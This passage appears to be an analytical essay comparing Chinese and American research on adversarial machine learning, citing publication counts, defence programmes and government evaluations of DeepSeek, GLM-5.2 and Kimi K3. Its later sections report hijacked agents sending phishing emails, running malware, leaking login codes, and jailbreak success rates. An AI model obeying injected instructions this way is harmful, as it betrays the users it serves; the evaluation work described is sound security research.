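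The lack of a known Chinese case is only weak evidence that none exists. As Hershkovitz points out, an attacker can plant poison that stays inactive until a crisis, and a military that had done this would keep it secret. Finding a backdoor in an American model wouldn't prove there had been an attack. Staheli notes that backdoors can arise by accident, from mislabelled examples or poor data, so investigators would have to show that someone planted it before they could try to identify the attacker.

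## How China's work compares with that of other countries

From 2019 to 2024, researchers in China published 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning, about 50 percent more than researchers in the United States. The counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET at Georgetown University. China's annual output roughly doubled over the period, while American output fell by 9 percent. American articles received far more citations on average. Neither publication counts nor citation averages measure how hard a country's AI systems are to attack.

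### Articles and citations

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Articles on the top-cited list | Share of the country's articles on that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 854 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 218 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 201 | 20% |
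| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 139 | 22% |

According to ETO's *Documentation*, the top-cited list consists of the most-cited 10 percent of articles from each year. China's 1,084 articles make up 32 percent of the list, so the list has about 3,400 articles. That is consistent with the 10 percent figure, because ETO counted roughly 33,000 articles worldwide.

A country whose articles were exactly average would have 10 percent of them on the list. China's share is slightly above that, and the United States' share is slightly higher than China's. India's output grew almost fivefold, but only 5 percent of its articles made the list. Singapore publishes far less, but more than 20 percent of its articles are on the list.

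American articles average 43.3 citations and Chinese ones 25.9, a much wider gap than the one between their shares on the top-cited list, 14 and 12 percent. Most of the gap in citations comes from a few very highly cited American articles. American articles on the list average 226.4 citations and Chinese ones 129.2, while articles that didn't make the list average about 13 in the United States and 12 in China. China also published more of its articles recently, which lowers its average because they have had less time to be cited. The founding papers on adversarial examples and backdoors, which came largely from American laboratories, are not in these figures because they appeared before 2019.

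Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has 545, Tsinghua University 384 and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences 355, though the academy runs that university and some authors probably list both. The only foreign institution in the top ten is Nanyang Technological University, whose 282 articles make up 44 percent of Singapore's total. Nine of the ten institutions with the most top-cited articles are also Chinese, including Tsinghua with 89 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 88. No American university is in either top ten, so American research must be spread over more institutions.

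American and Chinese companies are more evenly matched. Microsoft published 140 articles, Tencent 128, Alibaba 125 and IBM 120. The top ten consists of five American and five Chinese companies, including State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, but not DeepSeek. Nvidia is last of the ten with 32 articles, but these have an average of 238.9 citations each.

### What the counts leave out

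ETO counts an article once for each country where one of its authors works. The paper on picture-specific backdoor triggers had a co-author at the University at Buffalo, so it would count in full for both China and the United States. The two countries' totals therefore overlap.

The count includes only articles with an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals print English abstracts, but ETO's database contains few Chinese-language publications because Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain. China's real output is therefore larger than the 8,984 articles counted.

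ETO's counts also omit unpublished research. In China this may include military research. In the United States it probably includes a good deal of work inside the companies that build the leading models, since a company has little reason to publicize a weakness it hasn't fixed. It is unclear which country's research is undercounted more. ETO uses statistical models to decide which articles belong to the field, and it warns against using its counts to judge which country is "ahead".

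The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank, divides credit for each paper among its authors. If four authors work in China and one in the United States, ETO counts one article for each country, whereas ASPI gives China 0.8 and the United States 0.2. ASPI's 2023 report *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* covers the most-cited 10 percent of papers published from 2018 to 2022. In "adversarial AI", a category that includes reverse engineering, China's share was 30.9 percent and the American share 25.1 percent. ETO's figures for top-cited articles are 32 and 26 percent. The two organisations used different databases, years and counting rules, so their agreement is good evidence that China had a modest lead in influential papers.

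ASPI also calculated a combined share for the United States, Britain and Australia, the members of the AUKUS security partnership. At 33.7 percent, it put them ahead of China. The grouping suited a study written for AUKUS, but the order depends on which countries are combined. Seven of the ten leading institutions were in China, although the University of California ranked first, probably because ASPI treats its campuses as a single institution. ASPI still rated the risk of a Chinese monopoly as low, because China had only 1.23 times as much research as the United States and a higher rating requires at least twice as much.

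The 2026 edition of ASPI's tracker, covering papers from 2021 to 2025, ranks China first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition, according to *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. The summary gives no separate figure for adversarial AI, but it reports that China's share rose in all 74 technologies. India now ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the 69 technologies that China leads. Australia was in the top five for adversarial AI in the December 2025 edition, according to Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner*. It seems to have kept its place, since the only top-five position it has lost since then is in hydrogen and ammonia. ASPI presents its tracker as a measure of research effort and a guide to future strength rather than a measure of current capability.

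### American programmes and European law

American defence and intelligence agencies fund several programmes on attacks against machine learning. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran one called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and the programme looked for defences that would stop whole categories of attack. It also aimed to develop a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, and tests based on realistic scenarios instead of simple accuracy scores.

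The GARD researchers, from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and elsewhere, released their tools to the public. With Armory, developers can test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks and the defences against them. The APRICOT image set helps researchers study printed patches that fool object detectors in real scenes. Google contributed "test dummies", which represent common defence ideas, for researchers to practise breaking. By March 2024 DARPA had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

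TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, gave research teams models with and without backdoors, then tested the teams' detectors on unseen models. BackdoorBench does something similar for Chinese researchers, but academics set it up on their own initiative. DARPA's newer programme, SABER, is building a team to attack AI-enabled military systems with physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as adversarial examples. The programme aims for realistic conditions, which most academic papers lack.

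Like RealSafe, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can help attackers as well as defenders, and anyone can download it, including a laboratory in Beijing.

Two government institutes test finished models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American agency that published the taxonomy of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in the study of 250 poisoned documents. Neither can take a product off the market, but both publish some of their results. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the security of some Chinese models from CAISI than from the CAC, which does not publish companies' test results.

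The European Union's main instrument is the AI Act of 2024. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls safety equipment in a power grid, will have to take suitable measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already carry out adversarial testing. Neither the Act nor China's standards for generative AI set a maximum attack success rate, but the Chinese standards set pass marks for prohibited content and the Act does not. The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's use, whereas the Chinese standards are aimed mainly at public chatbots.

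American programmes concentrate on military systems and on weaknesses in the models themselves, while European law focuses on dangerous uses. Chinese grants fund much the same technical research as American ones, but Chinese standards, and campaigns such as the CAC's in 2026, focus more on the content that chatbots and websites show the public.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's published parameters on its own computers instead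 of using the company's online service.

CAISI tested agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, by giving agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and exposing them to malicious instructions. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login details. In the jailbreak test, CAISI asked the models openly malicious questions using a common technique for getting around refusals.

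| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow malicious instructions, on average | 12 times as often (R1-0528) | baseline |
| Agents try to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Models answer malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

The figures Ticong reports for login codes are more informative than the ratio in the first row, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 against 5. At a success rate of 37 percent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 4 percent, the attacker needs about 56 attempts for the same chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, but the American models clearly weren't safe either, although attacking them took more attempts.

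Of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528 was the most secure and V3.1 was the most capable. A company that upgraded from R1-0528 to V3.1 for better performance would have got a less secure agent.

The hijacking result matters more to a business than the jailbreak result, because the business that runs a hijacked agent is itself the victim.

In a public competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which draws on a paper that CAISI wrote with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, reports that the models differed greatly in security and that more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked against the more robust models often worked against less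 robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

### Later tests, and a better result

CAISI's next reports on Chinese models left out hijacking. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, covered ability and political censorship. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost, and put it about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and DeepSeek couldn't have trained on the ones that were not public. A developer that publishes its own security scores can also choose tests that favor its model.

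CAISI tested security again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an open-weight model that Hugging Face had found useful after its break-in. CAISI placed the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It tested 12 combinations of four things an attacker might want the agent to do and three places to hide the instruction. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice cases and used the most effective one in the real test. This is harder for the model than an average attack, and closer to what an attacker would do.

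None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This differs strikingly from the DeepSeek results, though the two tests may not be directly comparable. GLM-5.2's true hijacking rate could still be above zero. For example, a model that is not hijacked in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent. Z.ai may also have trained the model to resist well-known attacks, in which case an attacker would only need a new one.

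CAISI tested for that with a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. Breaking GLM-5.2 seemed to take more attempts than breaking the other open-weight models, but fewer than breaking the closed American ones. The search covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs, so CAISI reasonably wrote that GLM-5.2 was only "probably" more robust than its open-weight rivals.

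CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 malicious questions about hacking and 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the questions, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten practical tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software and contained no openly malicious request. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

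*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in another Chinese model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes tested how well the model could attack other systems, so the result does not show how easily someone could hijack it.

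### Can an American institute judge Chinese models fairly?

Chinese officials have complained about foreign evaluations. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong of the CAC accused "some countries" of using their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports and discredit other countries' AI. She classed this, along with export controls, as "technological hegemony". Global Times, which reported her remarks, did not mention a specific report or error.

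Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the DeepSeek evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He is right that a model that follows a stranger's instructions isn't necessarily spyware. But the hijacking and jailbreak tests measured how easily outsiders could misuse DeepSeek's models, so the absence of spyware doesn't make those results wrong.

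CAISI has a stake in the outcome. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI itself called the results preliminary, acknowledged that its measurements had limitations and said that it wasn't endorsing any model.

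Politicians used the report anyway. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a Republican senator's June 2026 letter about the institute, cites its work on DeepSeek as a way for businesses to avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". It links to the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which contains no results for hijacking or jailbreaks.

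The objection about test conditions is harder to answer because, in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' extra filters but the Chinese models without any. CAISI explains that a company running an open-weight model itself would get it without those filters. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the two, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. To find out, CAISI would have to compare open-weight models from both countries under the same conditions. Its 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the summary gives only averages for the American group.

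CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark secret so that developers can't train on it, but this also prevents DeepSeek and Z.ai from rerunning it. They would have to trust the results of an institute in the same department that imposes export controls on China.

Since 2025, CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models, so it doesn't seem to be trying to make them all look bad. The 2025 report claimed that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also published GLM-5.2's good result against public attacks. It has tested American models for the same weakness, including in earlier experiments that used AgentDojo to study hijacking of agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easier to attack is strong because the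 gaps were very large, but it doesn't show that every Chinese model released since then is also easier to attack.

Chinese developers could strengthen their case by publishing their own security tests. Z.ai reported no results for agent hijacking or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. Huawei and Zhejiang University modified a DeepSeek model to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei claims blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. The claim is hard to interpret without a list of those threats, since *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, can cover forbidden political topics as well as attacks. It would also be more convincing if an outside group had tested the model with attacks its developers hadn't seen.

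### Fewer joint papers with America

Collaboration between American and Chinese scientists peaked in 2019 and has since declined, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which draws on more than 7 million papers in ASPI's tracker. Nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 involved American scientists, compared with slightly more than a quarter now, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

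ASPI measures the intensity of cooperation between countries A and B as

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A · R_B)

Here C is the amount of joint work, with less weight for papers that also involve other countries, and R_A and R_B are the two countries' total outputs. By this measure, cooperation between the United States and China is falling back towards its 2005 level.

Collaboration intensity can fall even if the amount of joint work doesn't. In adversarial machine learning, China's output rose to 2.05 times its earlier level and American output fell to 0.91 times, based on ETO's growth figures. The formula's denominator therefore grew by a factor of √(2.05 × 0.91), or about 1.37, so intensity would have dropped by 27 percent even if the amount of joint work had stayed the same. ASPI has better evidence of a real decline, because the amount of joint work across its 74 technologies has also fallen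 since 2019.

ASPI links the decline to American security policy, above all the Justice Department's China Initiative. The department meant to prosecute economic espionage but mostly charged academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties in federal grant applications. The Biden administration later narrowed the science agreement between the two countries. Other governments also became more cautious. Britain's national funding agency spent £112 million on joint research with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Australia's main grants body cut its funding for projects with Chinese partners from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

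Chinese researchers have found other partners. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th among China's most intensive partners in 2005 to eighth in 2024, and Pakistan had reached seventh by 2019. Older personal ties may also last for some time. In the 23 technologies that ASPI studied for AUKUS, 14.2 percent of China-based researchers who wrote highly cited papers had trained as postgraduates in the United States, Britain or Australia.

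None of these cooperation figures is specific to adversarial machine learning, and ETO's tables don't show which countries' researchers co-write papers. Two of the more recent backdoor papers had authors in Singapore. Singapore may have taken over some of America's role in the field, but a handful of papers isn't enough to prove it.
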